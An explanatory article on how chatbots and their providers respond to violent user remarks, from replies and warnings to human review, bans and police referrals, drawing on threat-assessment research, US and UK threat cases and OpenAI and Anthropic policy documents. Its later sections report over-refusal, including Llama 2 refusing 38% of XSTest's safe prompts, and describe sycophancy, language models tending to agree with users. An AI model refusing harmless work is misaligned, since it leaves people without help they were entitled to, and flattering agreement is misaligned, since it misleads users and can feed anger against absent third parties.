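# Violent remarks to chatbots: when to answer, warn, refuse or report to the police

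## What can a chatbot and its provider do when a user says something violent?

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary written language, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. People use chatbots to work, look things up and confide, and some of what they type is violent. They may write a joke about a colleague, a tirade against a relative, a scene from a novel or, now and then, a plan to hurt someone. Some chatbot companies scan conversations for signs of danger, have staff read the worrying ones, and occasionally take what they find to the police. OpenAI did so more than 200 times between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). People disagree about how the chatbot should reply, when the company should involve the police, and whether it may do so without the user's knowledge.

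Three invented remarks show the range of what users write.

- **The boss remark.** A user writes that they will kill their boss if he calls one more meeting.
- **The ex-partner message.** A user writes a long, angry account of a former partner, and at the end of it says that they want to kill her.
- **The gun message.** A user names a person they mean to kill, mentions a gun they have just bought, and gives a day.

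The boss remark is almost certainly a hyperbolic remark, a violent exaggeration that the speaker does not mean literally. The ex-partner message could well be venting, which is expressing real anger, sometimes in violent words, without a plan to act. It could also be more serious, and the text alone may not show which it is. The gun message looks like a plan, though a thriller writer or a bored teenager could type the same words.

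### Who can respond, and how

Both the model and the provider can respond to a violent message, and news stories often fail to distinguish them. The model is the trained program that writes the replies. It responds within seconds, almost entirely through what it writes. The provider is the company that runs the chatbot. It stores the conversation, knows which account it came from, employs people who can read it, and can call the police. The provider also runs automated systems, separate from the model, that scan conversations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists several of these, including classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as "threat" and "no threat") and blocklists.

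The model, the automated systems and the staff together have about ten possible responses. The table lists them roughly in order of severity for the user.

| Response | Who acts | What the user sees | Can anyone undo it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer normally | Model | An ordinary reply | Nothing needs undoing, unless the reply held dangerous information, which nobody can take back |
| Ask what the user means | Model | A question | Yes, the user explains and the chat goes on |
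| Calm the user and point to help | Model | Sympathy, perhaps a helpline or a suggestion to call a friend | Yes |
| Warn | Model or provider | A statement that the remark crossed a line, and what may follow | Mostly, though the user now knows that someone may be watching |
| Refuse | Model | A reply that declines to help or to continue | Yes, the user can rephrase or look elsewhere |
| End the chat | Automated system | A closed conversation | Yes, the user can start another |
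| Send to human review | Automated system flags, staff read | Usually nothing | Staff can dismiss the flag, but they have read the chat |
| Ban | Staff | A disabled account | Yes, if an appeal succeeds |
| Alert a parent or trusted contact | Automated system, then staff | Depends on the scheme | No, though a second message can correct the first |
| Tell the police | Staff | Often nothing until the police make contact | Hardly |

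The chatbot and its provider don't have to work through this list one step at a time. The model could refuse the gun message at once, the scanning system could flag it in the same minute, and the provider could ban the user and call the police later that day. The remark about the boss should get only a joke or some sympathy about meetings.

The model's own options also overlap. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) described a training method called safe completions, in which the model gives a partial or high-level answer when full detail could be unsafe. A single reply to the ex-partner message could therefore take the anger seriously, ask whether the user is thinking of doing anything, and leave out any help with finding her. The same notice discussed calming people and steering them towards help mostly in relation to suicide, with helplines for users who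 wanted to hurt themselves. For users planning to hurt others, it described human review instead. By May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) also covered harm to others. It described training the model to refuse, de-escalate and guide the user towards support when earlier parts of a conversation make a later request more concerning.

The coding instructions in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) count a chatbot's message as discouraging violence only if it explicitly steers the user away from physically harming other people. Violence in video games, fiction, role-play or metaphor doesn't count. The definition does include messages that discourage violence when the user never clearly indicated any plan, as a model would do if it answered the boss remark with a lecture.

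On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to close a conversation automatically when the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone (Constantin, *ChatGPT teen safety*, 2026). The first closed chat has little effect on the user. After several, OpenAI may pause the account for a while, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). A pause is more severe than a closed chat but less severe than a ban.

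The user normally sees no sign of human review. It starts when an automated system flags a conversation for someone to examine. Staff then read the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. OpenAI says it uses human reviewers because automated systems can pick up a worrying signal without capturing intent or nuance. The reviewers may dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules, or pass the case up for a closer look. Even if they dismiss it, a stranger has read what the user typed to a machine. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that one reviewer felt she read people's diaries for a living. It describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the volume of disturbing messages, so a flag does not guarantee a prompt review.

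A ban is harsher than anything the model can do, but it still involves only the company and the user. When OpenAI bans someone, it disables the account, may close the user's other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. Most of OpenAI's enforcement against violent use goes no further than a ban.

A provider can alert someone close to the user. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature lets an adult nominate a friend or relative whom the company may notify in a crisis. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and encourages the user to reach out to that person directly. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact gets a short message with no transcript. The feature covers only self-harm, so none of the three remarks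 would trigger it. Constantin reports that since July 2026 OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. OpenAI describes no equivalent for an adult who threatens somebody else, and the next step it names after a ban is contacting the police.

That last step is a referral, a provider's decision to pass a user's conversation or identity to the police on its own initiative. This differs from answering a police request. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests from governments and 146 requests for the content of conversations in the first half of 2026. In the following three months, OpenAI referred more than 200 cases. The periods differ, and the countries may too, but referrals are clearly no longer rare compared with the older practice of answering requests.

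Most of the examples here come from OpenAI because it has described its steps in more detail than its competitors have. Other providers claim similar powers in fewer words. For example, *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) quotes a single sentence from Meta's terms of service that lists notifying the user, offering help, removing content, disabling the account and contacting law enforcement.

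### Why refusing and reporting are different kinds of act

It is tempting to treat a referral as a very strong refusal. I̶n̶ practice the two have little in common.

When a chatbot refuses a request, it withholds only its own help, and the user can still ask elsewhere. Reporting the user to the police has more serious consequences, because the police can question, search and arrest them.

Cheon and colleagues give a useful way to see this. They borrow a theory of privacy called contextual integrity, which holds that information always moves under the norms of some setting, and that a new recipient or a new purpose needs a fresh justification. They then follow a conversation through five stages:

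1. In the conversation itself, the user writes to the model in order to get a reply.
2. At detection, an automated system processes the same text to look for risk.
3. At review, a member of staff reads it and decides whether to refer it.
4. At referral, the police receive it, possibly with account details.
5. In subsequent use, prosecutors and courts may work with it, and the purpose shifts from preventing harm to punishing someone.

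A refusal happens within the first stage, so nobody new learns of the remark. A referral takes the text through the remaining stages, and by the end the provider no longer controls it. Cheon and colleagues point out that a company can limit what it hands over, but that investigators, prosecutors and courts decide what happens next.

In a Brazilian case, according to a press report that Rijo relays, OpenAI passed information about a user to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Police arrested a man they accused of discussing plans to kill his young son and attack officers. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that investigators received only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved the boy's life if the accusation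 is true, but no apology or restored account could undo the 54 days in custody, whether or not the man is guilty.

Refusing and reporting also call for different judgments. To refuse, the model mainly has to judge whether its answer would help somebody do harm, so it can decline without suspecting the person who asked. OpenAI's limits on detail about past mass attacks, for example, apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking", so a historian and a would-be attacker get the same reply. To report a user, the provider has to judge whether that person is likely to hurt someone.

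Refusal and referral can therefore occur separately. Refusal without referral is the usual case, as when a model declines to write a murder scene for a novelist. Referral without refusal is also possible. The gun message, for example, contains no request, so the model has nothing to decline. It might answer with patience and concern while a scanning system flags the conversation and staff prepare to call the police.

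A ban rests on a judgment about the user, but it can't replace a referral to the police because it doesn't take away any weapons the user has. In June 2025 OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence and did not tell the police. In February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

The user also sees a refusal but may not know about a referral. Covert reporting is a referral that the provider makes without telling the user beforehand or at the time. The term applies whether or not the user hears about it later. Cheon and colleagues examined the public documents of six American companies, and none of the companies said that it notifies users after a referral. With Trusted Contact, by contrast, the user chooses the recipient in advance and learns that a message may go out.

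### The two errors

A provider can miss a real danger. Its automated system might fail to flag the gun message, or a reviewer might take it for fiction, and someone could die. A provider can also report a false positive, a harmless user treated as dangerous. For example, police might visit the user who wrote the ex-partner message only to get the anger out.

Missed dangers and false positives harm different people. The victim of a missed danger may never have used a chatbot, and the former partner does not know that the conversation exists. A false positive harms the user, and how much depends on the response. A needless question about the boss remark takes a few seconds to answer. Over-refusal (refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one) sends a crime writer to another service. A mistaken ban lasts until an appeal succeeds. A mistaken referral to the police can end in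 an arrest, so it makes sense to require much stronger evidence for a referral than for a question.

A provider's referral threshold is how much evidence it requires before reporting a user to the police. OpenAI's threshold is "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". If the provider has the same information, lowering the threshold catches more real dangers but also reports more harmless people, and raising it does the reverse. The provider can reduce both missed dangers and mistaken reports only by getting better information.

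The three remarks are fairly easy to sort under most thresholds. In their test cases, Cheon and colleagues would not refer a user to the police for an angry wish to kill someone, with no means, timing or preparation, though the user might need a pointer to counselling. They would refer a user who threatens to harm a particular person tonight with a knife the user already has. Their harder case is a user who has bought a gun for an attack but has not set a date or place. They would allow a referral in that case only as a narrow exception, after a person has confirmed from the surrounding conversation that the user intends the attack and has a realistic chance of carrying it out.

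No one outside the companies knows how often providers make either error. OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but Rijo notes that the company's announcement did not say how many arrests or charges there were, or how many conversations the 200 cases came from. OpenAI has promised its first Community Safety Report for early 2027 but has not listed the figures it will contain.

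## How can a joke or an outburst be told from a real threat?

Reviewers who report a harmless user or dismiss a dangerous one have often misread what the user meant. People judge what others mean all day and rarely notice. When someone in an office kitchen says they will murder whoever finished the milk, coworkers laugh or apologize rather than call the police.

### How listeners recognise exaggeration

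Listeners judge partly by the words. A hyperbolic remark often pairs a trivial cause with an enormous response, as the boss remark does, or makes the violence depend on something that will never happen. Sometimes the speaker couldn't carry out the act. *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media* (2025), a collection of posts labelled as violent or not, doesn't count an ordinary user's post about deploying the US military as violent, because an ordinary user can't deploy it, though the same post from President Trump could have counted.

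The other cues lie outside the words. A grin or a mock-serious voice signals a joke. Friends also know whether the speaker often talks like this and has ever hit anyone. A stranger can still see whether the speaker's friends are laughing or edging away.

A typed chat lacks most of these cues. Capital letters, punctuation and emoji can convey some tone, though people use them very differently. The model can draw on earlier messages, and in some products on notes from earlier conversations, but these contain only what the user chose to type. No other listeners are present whose reactions might help, and the chatbot's reply can't substitute for a listener's reaction because the model generates it from the same text that a reviewer will read later.

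It's hard to know whether a violent remark is more likely to be sincere when it's made to a chatbot, with no other person present. It might be, since people usually joke to make someone laugh. But people also joke with chatbots and swear at them, and they may use stronger language because there is nobody there to frighten.

Speakers can fake the cues that suggest a joke. The man who attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 filled his manifesto with irony, quotation and internet in-jokes. According to *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), he did this so that people and software scanning the text would misread it. A joking tone makes a remark less likely to be a serious threat but doesn't rule one out.

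### What courts count as a threat

Courts have made some of these cues part of the law. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects much violent talk, but not what lawyers call a "true threat".

In August 1966 an 18-year-old joined a discussion group at a rally in Washington. He had just received his draft classification and said he would not go. He said that if the Army ever made him carry a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Lyndon Johnson. An Army counter-intelligence investigator heard him, and a jury later convicted him of threatening the president.

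In *Watts v. United States* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction and called the remark "political hyperbole". The Court relied on the setting, a political debate, and on the listeners' laughter. It also noted that the threat depended on his joining the Army, which he had vowed never to do. Justice William Douglas, who agreed, retold the story of a 15th-century innkeeper who was reputedly executed for imagining the king's death after he promised to make his son "heir to the Crown", meaning his inn of that name.

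*Watts* did not settle what a speaker must have in mind when making a threat. The question returned to the Court in the case of a man whose wife had left him in 2010. He posted violent rap lyrics on Facebook about her, his co-workers and others, along with notes that the lyrics were "fictitious", and said the writing was therapeutic. His employer fired him, and his wife obtained a court order for her protection. In one post he rewrote a comedy sketch about how it's illegal to say you want to kill the president, replacing the president with his wife. The couple had once watched the sketch together, which shows that a message can frighten someone even when it draws on a joke they share.

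The trial judge in *Elonis v. U.S.* told the jury that it could convict if a reasonable person would foresee that others would read the defendant's posts as threats. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that standard in 2015 because it would allow a conviction for mere carelessness. Under the federal law in question, it was enough that the speaker meant to threaten or knew that others would see a threat. The Court declined to decide whether recklessness would also be enough.

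In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment requires prosecutors in threat cases to prove that the speaker was at least reckless about how the words would be taken. According to the U.S. Courts' *Facts and Case Summary*, a man sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met. Some were oddly familiar, some suggested that he was watching her, and one told her to die. She blocked him repeatedly, but he kept opening new accounts. A Colorado jury convicted him under a standard based only on how reasonable people would take the messages, and the judge sentenced him to 54 months in prison. The Supreme Court set aside the state court's judgment by seven votes to two.

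Someone is reckless in this sense if they are aware of a substantial risk that others will take their words as a threat of violence and say them anyway. A speaker who never noticed that risk is not reckless, even if it was obvious to everyone else. The UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium* explains that requiring proof of a guilty state of mind makes some real threats harder to prosecute, but also gives people less reason to hold back lawful speech.

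Britain's best-known case of this kind is that of Paul Chambers, who was due to fly to Belfast in January 2010 when snow closed Robin Hood Airport in Yorkshire. He tweeted that the airport had "a week and a bit" to sort itself out, or he would blow it "sky high". A court convicted him of sending a menacing message and ordered him to pay a £384 fine and £600 in costs. He lost his first appeal. Two High Court judges could not agree on his second, and a panel of three cleared him in July 2012.

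The panel's reasons, as the media-law blog Inforrm (2012) reports them, resemble the usual signs of hyperbole. Chambers had written for his followers, and his language and punctuation didn't fit a serious warning. The people who read the tweet in the first days seem to have thought nothing of it. The judges also noted that he hadn't sent it to anyone at the airport or anyone responsible for security.

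That last reason shows why a provider can't simply borrow the courts' tests. Chambers's failure to warn the airport helped to clear him, but somebody planning a real bombing would also have good reason to keep quiet. The courts' tests deal with the fear that words cause and what the speaker understood about it. A prosecutor need not prove that the speaker was going to act, whereas a provider trying to prevent a killing needs to know whether the user will. Whether a private message to a chatbot counts as a threat sent to anyone is a separate legal question.

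### Making a threat and posing one

Threat assessment means judging whether a particular person may attack a particular target, and steering them away from doing so. The US Secret Service, which guards the president, pioneered the field. *Threat Assessment* (Fein, Vossekuil and Holden, 1995) set out the field's basic distinction between making a threat, which means expressing one, and posing a threat, which means having the intention and capacity to do harm. Many people who make threats are only venting, and some who pose a threat never make one.

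The best-known evidence for the distinction comes from a Secret Service study of all 83 people known to have attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent public figure in the United States between 1949 and 1996. *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (Fein and Vossekuil, 2000) reported that none of the 43 who carried out an attack had directly threatened the target beforehand. Fewer than a tenth of the 83 had sent a direct threat to the target or to a law enforcement agency.

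The study doesn't show that police can ignore people who make threats. It looked only at attackers and near-attackers, so it left out anyone whom a quick police visit had deterred, and Fein and Vossekuil accept that there may have been many such people. The 83 people it covered had also chosen their targets for their prominence, so its figures may not apply to someone who threatens a former partner. The National Academies' *Threatening Communications and Behavior* (2011) also warns against treating a direct threat as a sign of safety. It lists four findings in which between 21% and 41% of people who directly threatened a public figure later approached that person. Approaching someone is far less serious than attacking them, but these rates are high enough to justify checking.

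Threat assessors can learn so little from the wording of a threat that they look mainly at behaviour. Fein and colleagues suggest looking for signs that the person has shown an interest in particular targets, communicated with or about them, followed them, obtained or practised with a weapon, or tried to harm themselves or others. The assessor then asks whether the person is moving towards an attack or away from one. Making a will, giving away belongings or breaking a court order can each suggest that an attack is getting closer.

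For a remark in a chat, these ideas come down to six things to check:

- **Target:** has the user singled out a person or place?
- **Means:** does the user have a weapon, or a way of getting one?
- **Timing:** is there a date or an occasion?
- **Preparation:** has the user done anything towards an attack?
- **Persistence:** does the idea keep coming back?
- **Grievance:** does the user believe that the target has wronged them?

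Persistence is on the list because attacks on public figures were rarely impulsive. The idea developed over weeks, months or even years. Almost all of the 83 people had a history of grievances, and more than half had gone through a major upheaval in the year before, such as a loss or a public humiliation. A grievance alone is a weak sign, since many people have one. Preparation is much rarer, because someone who is only angry has no reason to make the effort.

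Threat assessors have far more information than a chatbot provider. They can interview the person, talk to relatives and colleagues, read police and medical records, and ask the target whether they are afraid. A provider normally has only what the user typed and some account details.

### Why leakage is common but a poor predictor

Leakage is when a person tells a third party, rather than the target, that they intend to harm someone. In the Secret Service study, two-thirds of the attackers and near-attackers had said or written something suggesting they were considering an attack. They said it to relatives, friends or colleagues, or wrote it in journals and diaries.

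Attackers leak their plans much more often than they threaten their targets, probably because a direct threat could prompt the target to hire guards or call the police. Telling a friend seems less risky, and writing in a diary seems safer still. Someone who has spent months on one idea may also want to talk about it, to get sympathy, to impress somebody or to be talked out of it. A chatbot can serve as both confidant and diary, so it's a natural place for leakage.

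The two-thirds figure comes from looking back at people who had already attacked or nearly done so, but a provider has to predict from a remark what its author will do next. That requires knowing how many people say similar things and never hurt anyone, which the Secret Service study didn't count. If, for every person who tries to kill someone, thousands write that they want to, then leakage could come before most attacks and still almost always be a false alarm. Looking for leakage would also miss some people, since about a third of the attackers and near-attackers had left no known hint.

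Leakage is therefore a good reason to look more closely at a conversation, but on its own it is a weak reason to call the police. If a user writes about killing a colleague and means it, that is leakage. If the user also says they waited outside the colleague's house, they have reported a step towards an attack.

### How school teams sort threats

American schools have probably produced the best data on how well people sort serious threats from the rest, because they assess thousands of cases and can see what the students do afterwards. Many use a method that Dewey Cornell's group developed at the University of Virginia, which Cornell (2025) describes in *Why Our Schools Need Behavioral Threat Assessment*. A team from several professions gathers information and follows a decision tree to class a threat as transient or substantive. A transient threat is one the team judges not to be serious,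 such as a joke or a passing outburst. A substantive threat is serious enough for the school to take protective action. In either case, the team tries to resolve the problem that led to the threat.

*Student attacks following a school threat assessment* (Kerere, Cornell and colleagues, 2025) covers 14,126 cases from 1,692 Florida schools. Students went on to attack in 1,533 of them, or 10.9%, and 38 cases involved a serious injury. *BTAM* (Daviess, 2026), a review of research on school threat assessment, presents the Florida results alongside those from 166 schools in five states. The table shows how often students attempted an attack after each judgment.

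| Team's judgment | Five-state sample | Florida |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transient | 8.0% | 7.0% |
| Serious substantive | 21.5% | 32.6% |
| Very serious substantive | 29.2% | 30.2% |

These rates imply that roughly a sixth to a third of the Florida cases were substantive threats, since a smaller share would put the overall attack rate below 10.9% and a larger one would put it above. The rest were transient or, in the team's view, not threats at all. Because that group is so large, even a low attack rate within it means many attacks.

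Most of these attacks were not shootings. Of the 234 attempts in the five-state sample, students carried out 177, and seven caused serious injury. The National Institute of Justice reports that none of the threats in a Virginia study led to serious physical harm. Schools there suspended 43% of the students, mostly for short periods, and 84% of all the students were able to return to their own school. Daviess also cites two large studies in which police or courts took action in only 1% and 1.8% of cases.

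The teams clearly do better than chance, but their error rate is harder to work out. About two-thirds of the students whose threats they judged substantive didn't attack. Some of these may not have been false positives, because the schools acted on the threats and may have prevented attacks. Protective action may also explain why very serious threats in Florida led to slightly fewer attacks than serious ones did. When a student attacked after making a threat judged transient, the team may have misjudged the student, or something may have happened later to make the situation worse.

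Underestimating a threat and overreacting to a joke can both do serious harm. Daviess describes a Denver student whom a school team rated a low-level risk despite his long record of threatening behaviour. In 2013 he killed another student and himself. The assessment had left out some of the available information, and the school hadn't followed up enough. In another case, a ten-year-old was arrested under a zero-tolerance policy over jokes that adults took for serious threats.

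### How well can people or software judge from the text alone?

Reliable error rates for judging sincerity from text are hard to find, mainly because researchers rarely learn what the writer meant. They can measure how often a program agrees with human labellers, but the labellers are guessing too. School teams could at least compare their judgments with what happened later. Recent work on text and speech shows more clearly where these judgments go wrong than how often they do.

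The number of remarks counted as threats can depend heavily on how a threat is defined. *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (2026) describes an automated tagger that marked threats in the speech of video clips, many of them from films. The tagger marked 715 lines when the definition included giving orders, but only 129 in the same clips when it was limited to threats of violence.

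Keyword searches can flag harmless remarks and miss worrying ones. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* points out that people use the word "threat" to report or condemn what somebody else said. Three human annotators agreed that 228 texts contained grievance, although a word list had scored those texts as almost free of it.

Longer instructions help, but they can leave the hardest decision to the labeller. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* defines violent intent as explicit threats, plans or desires to physically harm someone now or in the future. It excludes past intentions, fiction and metaphor. The ex-partner message would count because the user states a desire to kill her. The boss remark would not count if it is a metaphor, but the labeller must first decide whether it is.

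Automated judgments can also come too fast for anyone to consider context. In *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (Grimm, 2026), a researcher recounts reading about oil companies' lobbying against climate legislation in 2021 and venting on Twitter. He tweeted that he looked forward to three chief executives facing capital punishment for genocide. Within seconds, Twitter's software removed the tweet and locked his account. He appealed, arguing that he had been talking about a lawful trial. Twitter rejected the appeal by form email and left a second one unanswered for three weeks, so he gave up and deleted the tweet. The tweet did break Twitter's rule against wishing serious harm on people, but breaking that rule doesn't show that the writer will harm anyone.

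Current language models can follow irony and context far better than the filters of 2021, but they still have to work from what the user typed. If two people type the same words and only one of them owns a gun, no model can tell from the words which one it is. *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs* (2025) criticises earlier research for trusting models' judgments about violence without enough scrutiny, since models are limited in how well they read offline context and socially nuanced language.

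### Applying the criteria to the three remarks

The six criteria sort two of the example remarks fairly well. The table includes only what each message contains.

| | Boss remark | Ex-partner message | Gun message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target | The boss | The former partner | A named person |
| Means | None | None mentioned | A gun, just bought |
| Timing | The next meeting, as a figure of speech | None | A stated day |
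| Preparation | None | None mentioned | Buying the gun |
| Persistence | One line | One long message, history unknown | Unknown |
| Grievance | Too many meetings | Deep and personal | Unknown |

The boss remark has a target, a grievance and a rough timing. It is harmless because killing is so out of proportion to the grievance. Unlike the condition in *Watts*, this one will probably be met, perhaps within days, yet nobody expects a killing. The judgment would change if the user came back to the idea every evening or started asking when the boss leaves work.

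The gun message meets the most important criteria. If it's true, the user has a target, a weapon and a date, and has already taken a step towards the attack. The missing grievance does little to reduce the concern, since attackers don't always explain themselves. The user may still have made the message up, so a reviewer would check the rest of the conversation for signs of invention, such as a plot outline or a string of similar messages naming different people.

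A reviewer who believes every word of the ex-partner message may still not know what the user will do. The target is real and the grievance is strong, but both are just as typical of someone getting over a bad separation. The message doesn't mention means, timing or preparation, but the user may have left them out. The strong language doesn't settle the question, because people who are venting often choose the most violent words they can find.

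More information could settle whether the threat is real. The user might have gone to her house, broken a court order, bought a weapon or talked about suicide. Or the user might come back the next day, embarrassed, and ask for help with a flat-hunting spreadsheet. A school team would talk to the people involved and check again later, but a chatbot provider mostly has to rely on the user, who can lie or close the window. Asking can also be risky. Fein and colleagues warn that an interview may lead a desperate, suicidal person who has been stalking a former partner to act sooner because they feel time is running out.

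## What should the chatbot itself say?

The chatbot has to reply within seconds, long before anyone can find out whether the user is serious. It can play along, ask what the user means, acknowledge the anger and set a limit, or refuse. None of these replies suits all three example remarks.

| Reply | Boss remark | Ex-partner message | Gun message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Play along | The user gets the joke or sympathy they wanted | The user feels supported, but the reply may feed the anger | The reply may encourage a killing |
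| Ask what the user means | Settles a doubt that hardly exists, and sounds dense | May bring out a plan, though the user can lie | May show that the message is fiction, but wastes time if it isn't |
| Acknowledge the anger and set a limit | Sounds like a lecture | Keeps the user talking without taking their side against her | Gives the user a reason to stop, and somewhere to turn |
| Refuse flatly | Treats a joke as a crime | Gives no help with hurting her, but may end the only conversation the user is having about it | Gives no help, and makes no attempt to change the user's mind |

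Playing along with the boss remark works best if the chatbot jokes about the meetings, not the killing. It could offer to draft an excuse for missing the next one. If it invents ways for the boss to die, it adds violence the user didn't ask for and may encourage the user to go further.

If the chatbot played along with the ex-partner message, it would be agreeing that she deserves what the user wants to do to her. The chatbot has heard only one side, and language models tend to agree with users, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. It can acknowledge the user's feelings without endorsing the story. For example, it can safely write "You sound furious", but "she treated you terribly" would judge someone who can't give her side.

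A good reply to this message probably sets a limit and asks a question. The chatbot could say that it can see how much this hurts and that it won't help with anything that would harm her, then ask whether the user is thinking of doing something or is telling it how angry they are. The question gives a user who is venting an easy way to say so, but a user with a plan can give the same answer, so a reassuring reply is only weak evidence that the user won't hurt her.

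In reply to the gun message, the chatbot should first tell the user not to do it, then urge them to get away from the gun and from the person they named, and give an emergency number. It can ask about the motive later, but it shouldn't ask how the user would carry out the attack, because that invites them to work out the details. If the user is a thriller writer, this reply will only irritate them briefly and require a sentence of explanation.

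### What OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to do

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI revised it on 29 October 2026 with the aim that models use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version is built around five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, strengthening people's ability to choose for themselves, and acting with care.

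Two of these values, harm minimization and care, apply directly to violent remarks. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises harm minimization as respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, including the former partner, although she isn't in the conversation.

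According to OpenAI's April 2026 statement on community safety, the company trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence. It aims to let ChatGPT answer neutral questions asked for factual, historical, educational or preventive reasons, without giving operational detail. Constantin reports that OpenAI announced limits in October on discussing past mass attacks, but that users can still ask how an attack affected a community or how to spot warning signs.

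The user's earlier messages also affect the answer. A new part of the Model Spec covers how the model should use conversations and stored memories to judge what people intend. OpenAI also announced on 30 October that ChatGPT would be more conservative with information that could be misused when recent chats show warning signs of violence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not define those signs. Someone who sent the ex-partner message on Monday might therefore get a less detailed answer to a question about door locks on Thursday. That could protect the ex-partner, or it could leave a harmless person locked out of their own flat.

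Where the user's intent is unclear, the Model Spec favours checking over guessing. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually want as the user's decision. This approach works better for an email, which is the user's to send, than for a plan to hurt somebody, where the model has to keep to its limits even if the user reflects and still wants to go ahead.

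Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy closely, thinks many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. If he's right, OpenAI's written guidance will help least with cases like the ex-partner message. He also regrets that OpenAI treated passages on kindness and loving humanity as mere style guidance and removed them. Kindness matters quite a lot here, because the same limit can come across as concern or as a brush-off.

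Anthropic publishes what it calls a constitution, which describes the values and behaviour it wants from Claude and which it uses in training. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer judgment to fixed rules. Their example of a bad rule is to always recommend professional help when someone discusses emotional topics. They worry that a model trained on this rule would learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it's talking to. They also treat excessive caution as a risk, and write that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'".

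When a user's intent is ambiguous, the constitution directs Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of what they want. It also asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the message and choose the reply that works best across all of them. Nearly everyone who types the boss remark is joking, so a warning would annoy thousands of people for almost no benefit. Claude should refuse a request that could help somebody kill, even if very few of the people asking are dangerous. It may also refuse help it would otherwise give if the user clearly states a bad purpose.

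Under the constitution, Claude should consider the long-term wellbeing of users in distress without being paternalistic. For example, if a user says their boss will fire them unless the code gets fixed, Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to mention it. When a life is at risk, Claude should at least point to emergency services or basic safety information, even if the business that built the product has restricted it to other subjects. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to show local crisis services to people at risk of harming themselves and to encourage them to contact someone they trust.

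The two companies' approaches differ more in style than in how they would have a chatbot handle these three remarks. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as rules of action and the constitution as a document about character. Either document would support a light reply to the boss remark and a firm limit after the gun message. Under the constitution, Claude should also rule out, for now, reporting people to outsiders on its own initiative, so its response to a threat is mostly limited to what it writes.

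### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI used to train its models to decide whether a request was acceptable, and then either answer it fully or refuse. This works when the user's purpose is obvious, but works badly for dual-use questions, which have both harmless and harmful uses.

In August 2025, OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* illustrated the problem with a question about the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The person asking could be preparing for a holiday, doing a school project or building explosives. A model trained the old way might give a dangerous amount of detail if the question sounded innocent, or refuse to answer if it sounded suspicious.

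Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, assesses the model's reply rather than the user's request. It penalises replies that break the safety rules, with larger penalties for worse breaches. Among replies that follow the rules, it rewards the more helpful ones. A helpful reply can answer the question, or explain what the model won't provide and offer a safe alternative. OpenAI reported that this made its models safer and more helpful than refusal training did, especially on dual-use questions.

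Suppose the user who wrote the ex-partner message then asks where she lives now. A full answer could get her killed. A flat refusal would protect her, but it wouldn't help a user who needs to send her divorce papers. A safe completion would decline to find her but explain that a lawyer or the court can arrange for the papers to reach her, which would help a user with a genuine reason without helping one who wants to harm her.

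The method helps less when the user hasn't asked for anything, as in the gun message. The model could give a safe but useless reply, such as a polite sentence saying it can't discuss violence. How useful the reply is depends on what the trainers count as helpful to a person who has just announced a killing.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

To measure over-refusal, researchers give a model harmless requests that look dangerous and count how many it refuses. They also need to test it on harmful requests, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

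*XSTest* (Röttger and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first such tests. It has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. A typical safe prompt asks how to kill (stop) a Python process, a running computer program. Meta's Llama 2, with its standard instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts. Röttger and colleagues attributed much of this to models reacting to single words such as "kill" rather than to the whole sentence.

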